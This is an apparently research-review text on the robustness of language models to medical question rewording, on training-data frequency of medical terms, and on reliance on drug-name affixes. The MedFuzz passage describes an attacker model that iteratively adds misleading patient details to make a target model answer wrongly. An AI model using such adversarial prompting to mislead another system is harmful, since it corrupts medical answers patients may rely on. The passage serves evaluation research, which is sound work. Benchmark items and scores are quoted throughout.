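A program replaced medical terms in the questions with everyday equivalents from a published list. Four small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano, answered both versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points with the everyday terms, or 17 fewer right answers out of 1,200. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell the most, by 2.7 points, and GPT-4.1-nano's did not fall. With only 300 items per model, drops this small could be due to chance.

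The average may understate how much rewording lowers scores on exam questions. Scores fell by 2.3 points on MedQA but only 0.5 on the tweets, which probably contain few medical terms to replace. In PubMedQA, the researchers reworded only the question, so the passage still contained the professional terms. In one MedQA question, about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the program replaced the names of blood tests with lay terms in both the question and the options. Llama and Mistral switched from the right answer to a wrong one, perhaps because they could no longer match the findings to the options.

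Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, also found that plain language had little effect. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment works, once with positive wording and once with negative. A model's two answers pointed the same way 71.5% of the time in technical language and 71.9% in plain language. The summaries probably helped, because the models did not have to recall the evidence from a lay term alone.

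### Rephrasing the whole question

A full paraphrase changes both the words and the sentence structure. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, though on general questions and mostly with open models. They wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and gave 34 models the originals and the paraphrases. On average, models gave more than one answer across the six versions for 15–30% of questions, depending on the collection. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, but their ranking barely changed. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

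Paraphrasing medical questions can also change models' answers without lowering their overall accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing changed 8–23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) reports that paraphrasing questions about drug labels changed scores slightly in both directions. The score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.91 to 0.825, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.85 to 0.87 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.89 to 0.90.

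Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, went further and compared kinds of paraphrase. They collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays, nearly all of them about whether or where something appears in the image, and 92,856 paraphrases. Nine models that take both images and text answered them. The share of paraphrases that changed the answer depended on what the paraphrase did:

| Change | Example | Answers that flipped |
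|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | "pneumothorax" becomes "collapsed lung" | 6–8% |
| New sentence structure | active voice becomes passive | 10–15% |
| New way of asking whether a finding is there | "Is there X?" becomes "Is there any sign of X?" | 25–35% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan call the last group "negation-adjacent", although neither question in the example contains a negation. They excluded true reversals, such as "Is X absent?", because the right answer would change. But "any sign of" may prompt a yes on weaker evidence than "is there", so some of these flips could be reasonable. GPT-5-mini checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning of the original, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the same judgement on 91.6% of a sample of 500. Some of the remaining paraphrases probably differ in meaning.

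The 6–8% for synonyms isn't directly comparable with Zhao and Yang's 1.4 points for lay terms. The first figure is a flip rate, while the second is a drop in accuracy, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out.

GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 19.3% of paraphrases of questions about X-rays from a Boston hospital, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 22.8%. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested them on the 500 questions where paraphrasing had changed models' answers most often, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the two models usually change their answers.

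A low flip rate was sometimes a bad sign. MedGemma-27B's answers were consistent partly because it made little use of the X-ray. On one group of questions, it flipped about half as often as the smaller MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%). But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer as before 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for MedGemma-4B.

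The formality of a question, and not only unfamiliar vocabulary, can change a model's answer. The researchers traced some of the flips inside MedGemma-4B to a pattern of activity that tracks how formal a question is. The pattern is strong for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and weak for "Big heart?", and the model leans towards answering no when it is strong. In 158 cases where a paraphrase had changed the answer, cancelling the change in this pattern restored the original answer in 23 and weakened the shift in most of the others. Switching the pattern off for every question cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

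Leading questions have a smaller effect, at least when the model is given the evidence. Yun and colleagues asked questions in pairs such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?". The two answers agreed 72.0% of the time on what the trials had found. When they asked the positive version twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewording. This gap of 4.2 points grew to 7.7 in conversations of several turns, where the user kept pressing one view. Some of those turns also added a claim, such as a friend's good experience with the treatment, and so changed more than the wording.

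### A change of tone

Tone can matter more than vocabulary when a model has to judge how much care someone needs. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to change the tone of patients' messages. It added exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really" for a "colorful" version, and hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe" for an "uncertain" one. Hedging can change the facts as well as the tone, since "maybe I have chest pain" is a weaker claim than "I have chest pain".

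In the June 2025 study, colourful language had the largest effect of the changes to typing, tone and gender. With colourful language, advice on managing at home changed at a rate of 12.9% and moved towards less care at a rate of 6.5%. Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice at a rate of 7.8%, and removing all mention of gender changed it at a rate of 7.4%.

The same group later compared models with doctors in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases and asked the same three questions about care. Ten physicians supplied the reference answers, with three judging each case. On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate model on the original cases, but its score never fell by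 more than 3.6 points.

The new tone could have changed what the right advice was, so the researchers kept only the cases where most physicians gave the same answer before and after the change. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, averaged over two changes of tone and two of gender. The physicians gained 0.8. The comparison favours the physicians, because the researchers had removed the cases on which they changed their minds, but it does show that the models changed their advice in cases where doctors saw no reason to.

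None of those models is current, but *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested four newer ones. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score the most, by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98. The score is not a percentage of correct answers, so this drop is hard to compare with a drop in accuracy.

Xia's November 2026 study is the best evidence on the latest models. It used 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital, each rewritten in six styles: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialect-speaking and medically well informed. Eight models received every version three times in Chinese and three times in English, for a total of 115,200 requests. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy stayed between 97.9% and 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2's between 97.5% and 98.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's between 96.7% and 97.8%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol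 ranged from 91.3% to 94.0%. Results in English were equally steady.

The test was fairly easy, however. It covered 35 common conditions, and the models were told which hospital department the patient had come to, which narrows down the diagnosis. Every version also contained the same clinical facts. A real patient who is anxious or has little medical knowledge may leave some of them out, and the model then can't use them.

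### The order of the options

Moving the right answer from B to D changes no words, but it can affect the result if a model tends to choose certain letters. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* found that shifting the options lowered accuracy on its tissue-slide questions. Always choosing the most common correct letter in that collection would score 40.7%, so a bias towards that letter would inflate a model's accuracy until the options were shifted.

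The evidence for text-only models is older and less direct. Alkaeed cites a 2025 experiment in which reordering the options reduced GPT-4's accuracy by about 2–3%, but the task was to recognise paraphrases, not to answer medical questions.

### Added facts and false claims

Some studies that appear to test wording also add or change information, so their changes are not lexical perturbations. An inserted claim may not change the correct answer, but it gives the model new information to consider. Altering a clinical fact, such as a blood count, can change the correct answer. A model that responds to either kind of change may be misjudging evidence or using it properly, which is different from failing to recognise a synonym.

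In *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), one language model tries to make another answer MedQA questions incorrectly. The attacker sees a question and its correct answer, then adds details about the patient that should not change that answer. If the target still answers correctly, the attacker reads its reasoning and tries again, up to five times.

One question describes a six-year-old boy with jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, whose blood contains elongated, curved cells. The target correctly chose sickle cell disease. The attacker then added that the family was poor and used herbal remedies, that the parents came from a region where another inherited blood condition, haemoglobin C, is more common, and that a sibling had a third, alpha-thalassemia. The target switched to haemoglobin C. The physicians on the team judged that sickle cell disease was still the right answer, but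 family history is medical evidence in a question about inherited disease, so adding it changes more than the wording.

To check that the content of the additions mattered, and not just their length, the team wrote 30 harmless versions with the same sentence structure, in which, for example, the parents were researchers and the child was well nourished. None disturbed the target's answers as much as the original attack did. The other attacks the team tested this way gave weaker results, and some looked no different from chance. Even after five attempts per question, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as the average human candidate. Alkaeed nevertheless lists MedFuzz as a test of "minor rewording", which makes models look more sensitive to wording than Ness and colleagues showed.

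Zhao and Yang separately tested the effects of replacing medical terms and of placing a false health claim before each question, with a note that the evidence did not support the claim. The table gives the average loss across their four models, calculated from each model's results.

| Task | Points lost with everyday words | Points lost with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| PubMedQA | 1.5 | 5.8 |
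| Vaccine tweets | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| All three | 1.4 | 7.2 |

Overall, false claims lowered scores five times as much as everyday words did, but more than half of that drop came from the tweets. In one case, the researchers put the claim that natural immunity is always better than vaccination before a tweet that welcomed good news about a vaccine. All four models stopped classifying the tweet as favourable. They may have treated the claim as part of the opinion they had to classify, rather than accepting it as true. The gap was much narrower on the two sets of medical questions, where false claims lowered scores by 4.6 points and everyday words lowered them by 1.9.

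The results also varied widely between models. False claims lowered Mistral-7B's score by 12.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by only 2.4. Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals with and without false claims do not overlap, but in their table this is true only of Mistral-7B.

Irrelevant remarks can lower models' accuracy even when they are true. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by up to 17.9% when exam questions used a medical word in a non-medical sense or mentioned an unrelated health problem.

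### Which changes matter most, and where the studies disagree

Among changes that keep the meaning, tone has the largest measured effect on accuracy, though only in older models and on questions about how much care to give. Synonyms and lay terms usually lower accuracy only a little. They lower it less than the brand-name swaps in RABBITS do, perhaps because a lay term often describes the condition. Typing errors matter mainly when a system has to match the misspelt word to a record.

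Studies disagree most about tone. Xia found almost no effect and suggests that earlier studies found one because their models held conversations, in which a patient's manner can change what the model asks next. This can't fully explain the difference, because models in the 2025 and 2026 studies by Gourabathina's group also changed their advice after reading a single message. Xia may have found less effect because the models were better or because the task was easier. A diagnosis such as pneumonia follows from the facts, but whether someone can safely stay at home is often a close call, so a small change in wording can alter the answer. Testing the newest models on the questions about care would help to separate these two explanations.

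The studies also disagree about the direction of the error. In 2025, altered messages led models to recommend less care, while in 2026 they led models to recommend unnecessary visits and tests. The earlier result may partly reflect how rarely the models advised patients to manage at home before the messages were altered. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, which used three of the same models and two of the same sources of messages, models almost never gave that advice. When a rate is close to zero, even random changes mostly raise it.

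Some of the apparent effect of wording is ordinary variation between runs. Xia sent every request three times on the setting that should make answers most repeatable. Gemini 4 Carbon still named its leading diagnosis differently at least once in 8.0% of cases, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 20.2%. Rewriting the patient's history changed the text of Gemini's diagnosis in 5.5% of cases, but the new text never pointed to a different illness.

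## Do models know less about medical terms that were rare in their training text?

Language models are more likely to recall a fact if many of their training documents state it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that BLOOM-176B, an open model, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten relevant training documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. Models are also more likely to explain a medical abbreviation correctly if it is common in their training text, although the strongest models do far better than others on rare ones. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tested models on 100 abbreviations from hospital notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained 96 correctly, while Flan-T5, an older open model from Google, explained 38.

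### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal and colleagues treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Researchers call the appearance of two terms in the same document co-occurrence.

Co-occurrence is a rough measure. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. But co-occurrence works better than counting either name alone. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer, no longer predicted accuracy. A corpus can therefore mention a drug often and still lack a particular fact about it, and *Literature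 Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) describes safety facts that appear only on the drug's label.

Models could also do worse on obscure subjects if those questions were harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by looking at how accurately people answered the same kind of question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. Both people and models given the right paragraph were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the obscure questions were, if anything, easier once the information was available.

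In an experiment, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. On questions that had few to begin with, both models did about equally poorly.

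This is good evidence that the knowledge came from the documents. The researchers removed all the relevant documents at once, so the experiment shows little about how much a tenth or a hundredth document adds. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse in general. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that later studies also found lower accuracy on rarer facts.

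### MedLingo

Jia and colleagues built a test called MedLingo to find out whether models can read the shorthand in hospital notes. For instance, "EOMI" stands for "extraocular movements intact", meaning the patient's eyes move normally.

The researchers used a program to find possible abbreviations in 3,317 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised hospital records. They chose 100, some common in the notes and some rare. OpenAI's o1 helped to write a question about each, and the researchers edited the questions so that the context did not give away the answer. Models saw one worked example and then had to write out the meanings themselves. The example explains "creat" as creatine, although doctors test blood for creatinine. Three language models marked the answers, and the researchers settled the 4.6% on which the markers disagreed.

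| Model | Correct on MedLingo |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5 11B | 38% |
| Alpaca 7B | 50% |
| OLMo Instruct 7B | 54% |
| LLaMA 7B | 54% |
| LLaMA 13B | 55% |
| LLaMA 33B | 66% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

Jia and colleagues note that Flan-T5, Alpaca and OLMo rank in the same order by score as by training corpus size. This is weak evidence that corpus size affects scores, because OLMo got only four more questions right than Alpaca, and LLaMA 7B, which was trained on the same corpus as Alpaca, scored the same as OLMo.

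To estimate how often each abbreviation appeared in the training text, the researchers had to deal with letters that have several meanings. "CA" can stand for cancer or California, so a document that contains both "CA" and "cancer" may still be using "CA" for the state. They drew a sample of up to 500 documents containing the abbreviation and its full form, and asked GPT-4o in which of them the abbreviation had the medical meaning. They then scaled up:

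estimated relevant documents = (relevant documents in the sample ÷ documents in the sample) × all documents containing both terms.

Suppose 20,000 documents contain both "CA" and "cancer" (these numbers are invented), and GPT-4o labels 150 of a sample of 500 as using "CA" in its medical sense. That is 30%, so an estimated 6,000 of the documents use it that way.

Some documents use an abbreviation without spelling it out. To include them, Jia and colleagues made a second estimate in the same way from all documents containing the abbreviation, and for MedLingo they used the larger estimate. The second estimate is very coarse when the letters are common. If 10 million documents contain "CA", finding one relevant document in a sample of 500 gives an estimate of 20,000, and finding none gives an estimate of zero. Using the larger estimate also tends to raise the counts.

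### Hospital notes and web text

The shorthand that hospital staff use most is often nearly absent from the corpora. These are some of the counts for Dolma, the open corpus behind OLMo:

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Estimated documents in Dolma | Occurrences in MIMIC-IV discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
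| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| PRN | as needed | 91,284 | 1,043,282 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

One column counts documents and the other counts every occurrence, so comparing their rankings is more useful than comparing their counts. Across all 100 abbreviations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. A correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

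A likely reason is that people write about different things in the two places. Glioblastoma is an uncommon brain cancer with a large research literature. The heel-knee-shin test is a routine check of coordination, and few people outside a hospital have reason to abbreviate it. Every model in the accuracy table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the question about AVSS.

### How closely accuracy follows frequency

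Jia and colleagues calculated the correlation between frequency and accuracy on a second test, CASI, which has 5,887 short extracts from clinical notes and covers 147 meanings of 59 acronyms. For four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, the rank correlation between a meaning's estimated document count and the model's accuracy on it was between 0.56 and 0.72. With raw counts, which include unrelated uses such as "California", the correlation was lower, at 0.44 to 0.66. Jia and colleagues report no coefficient for MedLingo, but their charts show a similar pattern.

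Models' accuracy did not consistently correlate more strongly with counts in their own training corpus, or its nearest open equivalent, than with counts in other corpora. For example, LLaMA 7B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with counts in RedPajama, an open reproduction of its training corpus, and 0.64 with counts in Dolma. The RedPajama figures are less exact because its search index went offline during the study, and the researchers had to base part of the estimate on the other two corpora. The corpora also resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between five corpora in the number of relevant documents they held for each trivia question. A count in any of them partly reflects how well known something is.

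There were also large exceptions. LLaMA 7B got "PAC" right 60% of the time when it meant "post anesthesia care", although that meaning appeared in only an estimated 25 documents. It got "DC" right only 31% of the time when it meant "discharge", which appeared in about 29,000. It never got "AMA" right when it meant "advanced maternal age", which appeared in 844. DC can also mean direct current or the American capital, and AMA can also mean the American Medical Association, so more familiar meanings probably make a rarer one harder to identify. If so, accuracy could depend on a meaning's share of all the uses of an abbreviation as well as how many documents it appears in.

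### Disputed medical claims

Training text also contains false statements, and Jia and colleagues tested whether models repeat them. They chose 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, and asked the models about each one with a direct question ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and a leading question ("How does X cause Y?").

Four general models, Alpaca, Flan-T5, OLMo and Llama 3.1, supported the claim in 10% of their answers to direct questions and 31% of their answers to leading ones, or about 5 and 15 answers out of 48. Models with extra medical training supported it in 17% and 27%. All four general models correctly answered that no reliable evidence shows that chelation therapy, a treatment for metal poisoning, works against cancer. But when asked how it treats cancer, Flan-T5 said that doctors use it for that purpose.

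The researchers then estimated how many documents support each claim. They looked for documents in which the two key terms appear within 200 characters of each other, and used GPT-4o to sort these into supporting, opposing and neither. The claim linking vaccines to autism had the most supporting documents in Dolma, an estimated 46,000, but these were 31% of the documents that supported or opposed it. The claim that magnet therapy helps arthritis had an estimated 330 supporting documents, but these were 66% of the total for and against. Alpaca, Flan-T5 and OLMo all failed to deny the magnet claim. They also failed to deny that fluoride in drinking water raises the risk of cancer, a claim with 61% of documents in support.

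The proportion of supporting documents may therefore matter more than their number. This is plausible because a famous false claim attracts many refutations, and a model learns from those too. Across the 12 claims, a model's tendency to support a claim had a correlation of 0.28 with the share of supporting documents and −0.20 with their number. With so few claims, either correlation could be due to chance.

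### Brand names and generic names

Gallifant and colleagues counted drug names in four open corpora: Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. All four consist largely of web pages and other public text.

| Corpus | Median, generic names | Median, brand names | Mean, generic names | Mean, brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 136,682 | 698 | 564,151 | 234,138 |
| RedPajama | 42,549 | 84 | 161,227 | 29,561 |
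| The Pile | 28,074 | 19 | 96,309 | 4,757 |
| C4 | 5,454 | 26 | 27,973 | 9,941 |

In Dolma, the median count for generic names is 196 times the median for brand names, but the mean is only 2.4 times the brand mean. The brand counts are extremely skewed, with a few names appearing millions of times and most hardly appearing. If nine brands appeared 700 times each and a tenth brand appeared 2.3 million times, the median would be 700 and the mean about 231,000, close to the real figures.

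Some of the most frequent "brand names" may not be drugs. After the researchers removed everyday words, 581 generic names and 4,297 brand names remained. If the means cover all of them, the brand names appear about a billion times in total in Dolma and the generic names about 330 million times. A total three times as high is odd when the typical brand name is so rare, so the brand counts probably still include other words or names.

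The medians, however, probably understate how common the brand names in the RABBITS test were. The researchers counted names from a list with about seven brands for every generic, and many of those brands were obscure. The test used only one brand per drug, and the larger models recognised nearly all of them.

Rarity is still a plausible cause of the accuracy drop after a name swap. Gallifant and colleagues do not report whether models lost more accuracy on questions with rarer brands, which would help test this. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that rarity would be better measured by counting documents that mention a brand together with its generic name, or with the fact in question. Generic names also vary in frequency, and Ai2 reports that the rarer a drug was in Olmo 3's training text, the more the model's answers depended on the affix in the drug's name.

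### Definitions, examples and other kinds of question

A term's frequency in training text may matter more for some kinds of question than for others. In *TrackList*, Buhnila, Sinha and Constant (2025) took 6,170 medical terms translated from a French collection and asked small models for a definition, an example, another name, a plain-language paraphrase or an explanation. They tested three versions of OLMo, with 1 or 7 billion parameters, and Pythia-1b. They used BERTScore, an automatic measure, to rate how closely each answer resembled one written by a person.

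For the smallest OLMo, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of the term's document count was 0.27 for definitions, 0.15 for other names, 0.13 for explanations, 0.11 for paraphrases and 0.05 for examples. Even for definitions, frequency accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores. For Pythia-1b, the correlation for definitions was −0.10.

The scoring may hide part of the effect, because BERTScore can rate an answer highly for repeating the question's words. When asked for examples of severe motor disorders, a rare phrase, a model replied "The answer is severe motor disorders", while for cardiovascular disease, a common phrase, it replied "a heart attack". The term counts are also doubtful, because the most frequent "medical terms" in the collection include "life", which appears in 497 million documents, and "control", which often comes from computer code.

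Buhnila and colleagues conclude that models tend to be inaccurate on common terms and more accurate on rare ones, but nearly all their correlations are positive, which suggests the opposite. They also checked 400 answers by hand for invented content, but they report the results by model, not by how common the term was. The safer conclusion is that in very small models, a term's frequency is weakly related to how closely an answer matches a reference.

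### Is frequency the cause?

Terms that appear often in training text also tend to be easier, to have clearer explanations written about them and to matter more in practice. Any of these could raise accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment separates the effect of frequency from these other factors for trivia, but the medical studies mostly report correlations.

Models probably score lower on rare medical facts partly because the questions about them are harder. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts from SNOMED, a standard vocabulary of medical terms, and counted how often the two terms in each fact appear together in PubMed, a database of medical research. Scores on rare facts were 22.86% lower than on common ones for BioMedLM, a small medical model, and 16.86% lower for Llama 2. But the rare facts more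 often had several right answers, which makes a question harder to get fully right however much text a model was trained on.

How rare a disease is in the real world also complicates the question. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models the symptoms and other findings of 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Eight small open models put the right disease first in about 40% of cases when it affected at least one person in 100,000. For rarer diseases, the best of them did so in 4.6% of cases. Counting each disease once, instead of each patient, narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

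When Jiang and colleagues compared rare and less rare diseases that appeared about equally often in a text corpus, the gap in the models' performance between them barely narrowed, from 0.159 to 0.151. This suggests that something other than a lack of text makes rare diseases hard for the models, perhaps that their symptoms are harder to tell apart. But the researchers had too few matched pairs to rule out an effect of how often the diseases appeared in the text.

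The effect of source quality is still unknown. Jia and colleagues found that research publications supplied 96% of the sampled Dolma documents for "DLP" (dyslipidemia), while patient forums supplied 61% of those for "Abx" (antibiotics). Support for the disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. The researchers did not test whether a model learns more from a research paper than from a forum post. They also found many duplicates, and a page that appears a thousand times counts as a thousand documents.

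The closest evidence to a medical experiment comes from comparing models before and after extra training. MeLLaMA is a version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained further on medical papers and MIMIC hospital notes. It scored 84% on MedLingo, against 61% for the original, and did well on abbreviations that are common in notes but rare online. Meditron 70B, whose extra training used papers and clinical guidelines but no hospital notes, scored 81%, against 73% before its extra training. MeLLaMA may have been trained on the same notes that the MedLingo questions came from. This would inflate its score as a measure of general ability, but it would also support the idea that seeing a term more often helps.

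### Do larger models narrow the gap?

The four original LLaMA models were trained on the same corpus, so the rise in accuracy from 54% to 71% on MedLingo comes from their size. As the models got larger, they improved first on the more common abbreviations and then on the rarer ones. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose from 60% to 89% on the meaning of "PAC" that appeared in 25 documents, and from zero to 94% on "advanced maternal age". Jia and colleagues infer that a large model can learn most abbreviations from just a few documents.

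Kandpal and colleagues were much less hopeful in 2022. They extended the trend in the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times as many as BLOOM-176B has, to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate is for models that differ only in size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% on MedLingo, nearly as much as the older LLaMA 33B, so newer training methods and data can partly make up for having fewer parameters.

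Recent large models still perform poorly on rare diseases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, ranked the right disease first in 18.6% of Jiang and colleagues' ultra-rare cases, or 22.4% when allowed to reason in writing first. A simple program that compares a patient's findings with curated descriptions of diseases scored 25.6%, though that lead could be due to chance.

The strongest models may now have more trouble recalling rare facts than learning them, as Calderon and colleagues found for encyclopedic facts. MedLingo is now too easy to show whether the same is true of hospital shorthand, since a model from 2024 missed only four questions.

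## Do models know a drug, or only the ending of its name?

A small language model can often name the class of a drug it knows little about, because the generic name indicates the class. Anyone who recognises the ending -cillin can tell that ampicillin is an antibiotic without having read about it. Mo and colleagues measured how much models rely on such affixes, using 653 real drugs. The affix was the main influence on Olmo 3 7B's response for 12–18% of the drugs, depending on the type of question. For 51–59%, the model's response to the real name did not reliably differ from its response to a nonsense word.

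### Real, invented and nonsense names

The drugs come from the American Medical Association's list of 655 affixes, which gives an example drug for each. The researchers left out two drugs with irregular names and made up two names for each of the others. From ampicillin they made dimicillin, which keeps the affix but has an invented stem of the same length, and dimiglimto, in which the affix is invented too. The invented stems appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary, and the researchers searched Google to check that no medicine had the new names. If a model treats dimicillin as an antibiotic but rejects dimiglimto, the affix must be responsible.

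They asked about each name in two formats:

- **Multiple choice.** The model answers "What is dimicillin?" by choosing between the definition that fits the affix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug".
- **Open question.** The model answers in its own words whether the drug is effective and appropriate for a condition that the real drug treats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the answer treated the name as a real medicine. It matched human annotators on 92.3% of a sample of 300 answers.

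Seven of the ten models were general-purpose: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one of which reasons in writing before it answers. The other three, MedGemma-4B, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Meditron3-7B, had extra medical training.

The models did well on real names. With invented names, they chose the matching definition, or discussed the name as a medicine, more often when the affix was real than when it was nonsense. In the multiple-choice format, the larger models showed this tendency more strongly. In the open format, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT often accepted all three kinds of name, even though both are versions of Qwen2.5-7B with added medical training. Models could also treat an everyday word as a drug when it was combined with a real affix, as in "tablecillin".

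Models also extend word endings by analogy outside medicine. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested how an older model, GPT-J, turns invented adjectives into nouns, and concluded that analogy with known words plays a bigger part than researchers had thought.

Mo and colleagues attached ten invented stems to each affix and tested the resulting names on Olmo and Qwen. The affixes that most consistently produced the matching answer often belonged to cancer drugs that block one particular protein. It is unclear how many affixes work regardless of the stem, because the paper describes such affixes as few in its main text but widespread in an appendix.

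### Separating the affix from the rest of the name

These tests show that a model *can* use an affix when it has nothing else to go on. They don't show whether it relies on the affix when the drug is real. To find out, the researchers kept or replaced each half of a real drug's name separately, which gives four versions. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Version | Stem | Affix | Probability of the right definition |
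|---|---|---|---|
| RR: ampicillin | real | real | 0.90 |
| NR: dimicillin | invented | real | 0.70 |
| RN: ampiglimto | real | invented | 0.14 |
| NN: dimiglimto | invented | invented | 0.10 |

The total signal is the difference that the whole real name makes, *p*(RR) − *p*(NN), which is 0.80 here. Three scores divide it up:

affix score = (*p*(NR) − *p*(NN)) / (*p*(RR) − *p*(NN))

stem score = (*p*(RN) − *p*(NN)) / (*p*(RR) − *p*(NN))

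holistic score = (*p*(RR) − *p*(NR) − *p*(RN) + *p*(NN)) / (*p*(RR) − *p*(NN))

In the example, the affix score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, because the real affix alone raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.70. The stem score is 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05. The holistic score is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20. It measures the extra probability the model assigns only when both halves are real, as it would if it had learned about ampicillin in particular. The three scores always add up to 1, because *p*(NR) and *p*(RN) cancel when the numerators are added, leaving *p*(RR) − *p*(NN), which is the denominator.

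A score can still be negative or greater than 1. If a model responds more strongly to dimicillin than to ampicillin, the affix score is above 1 and the other two add up to less than zero.

Mo and colleagues averaged the scores over ten sets of invented names per drug. In the multiple-choice format, *p* is the probability of the right definition. In the open format, it is the probability of "yes" rather than "no", which they use as a proxy for whether the model treats the drug as real. The proxy is imperfect because a model may recognise a drug but still favour "no" if it rates the drug as unlikely to work for the condition.

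They then sorted the drugs. A drug has "no signal" if its average total signal, minus the standard deviation across the ten sets, is 0.1 or less. Otherwise, the highest score decides the category if it leads the next highest by at least 0.1. If the lead is smaller, the drug counts as mixed.

### Results for the 653 drugs

This part of the study needs the probabilities inside a model, which the companies behind Gemini and GPT-5-mini don't fully disclose. The researchers therefore ran it on three open models of about seven billion parameters each. The table gives the share of the 653 drugs in each category.

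| Model and format | No signal | Mainly affix | Mainly whole name | Mainly stem, or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, multiple choice | 59% | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, open | 51% | 12% | 26% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 38% | 32% | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open | 40% | 17% | 29% | 15% |
| Meditron3-7B, multiple choice | 37% | 31% | 23% | 8% |
| Meditron3-7B, open | 73% | 6% | 15% | 7% |

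All three models relied on the affix less in the open format. This makes sense because knowing a drug's class is often enough to pick out its definition, but deciding whether the drug suits a condition takes more specific knowledge.

Several things inflate the largest group, the drugs without a signal, including the choice of drugs. AMA's *United States Adopted Names approved stems* describes the list as a guide for coining new names, so each affix gets one example drug, whether it is used by a handful of experimental compounds or by drugs found in every pharmacy. Of the 653 names, 37 never appear in Olmo's training text, and 243 appear fewer than a thousand times. A sample weighted by how often doctors prescribe each drug would almost certainly contain fewer that the model didn't recognise.

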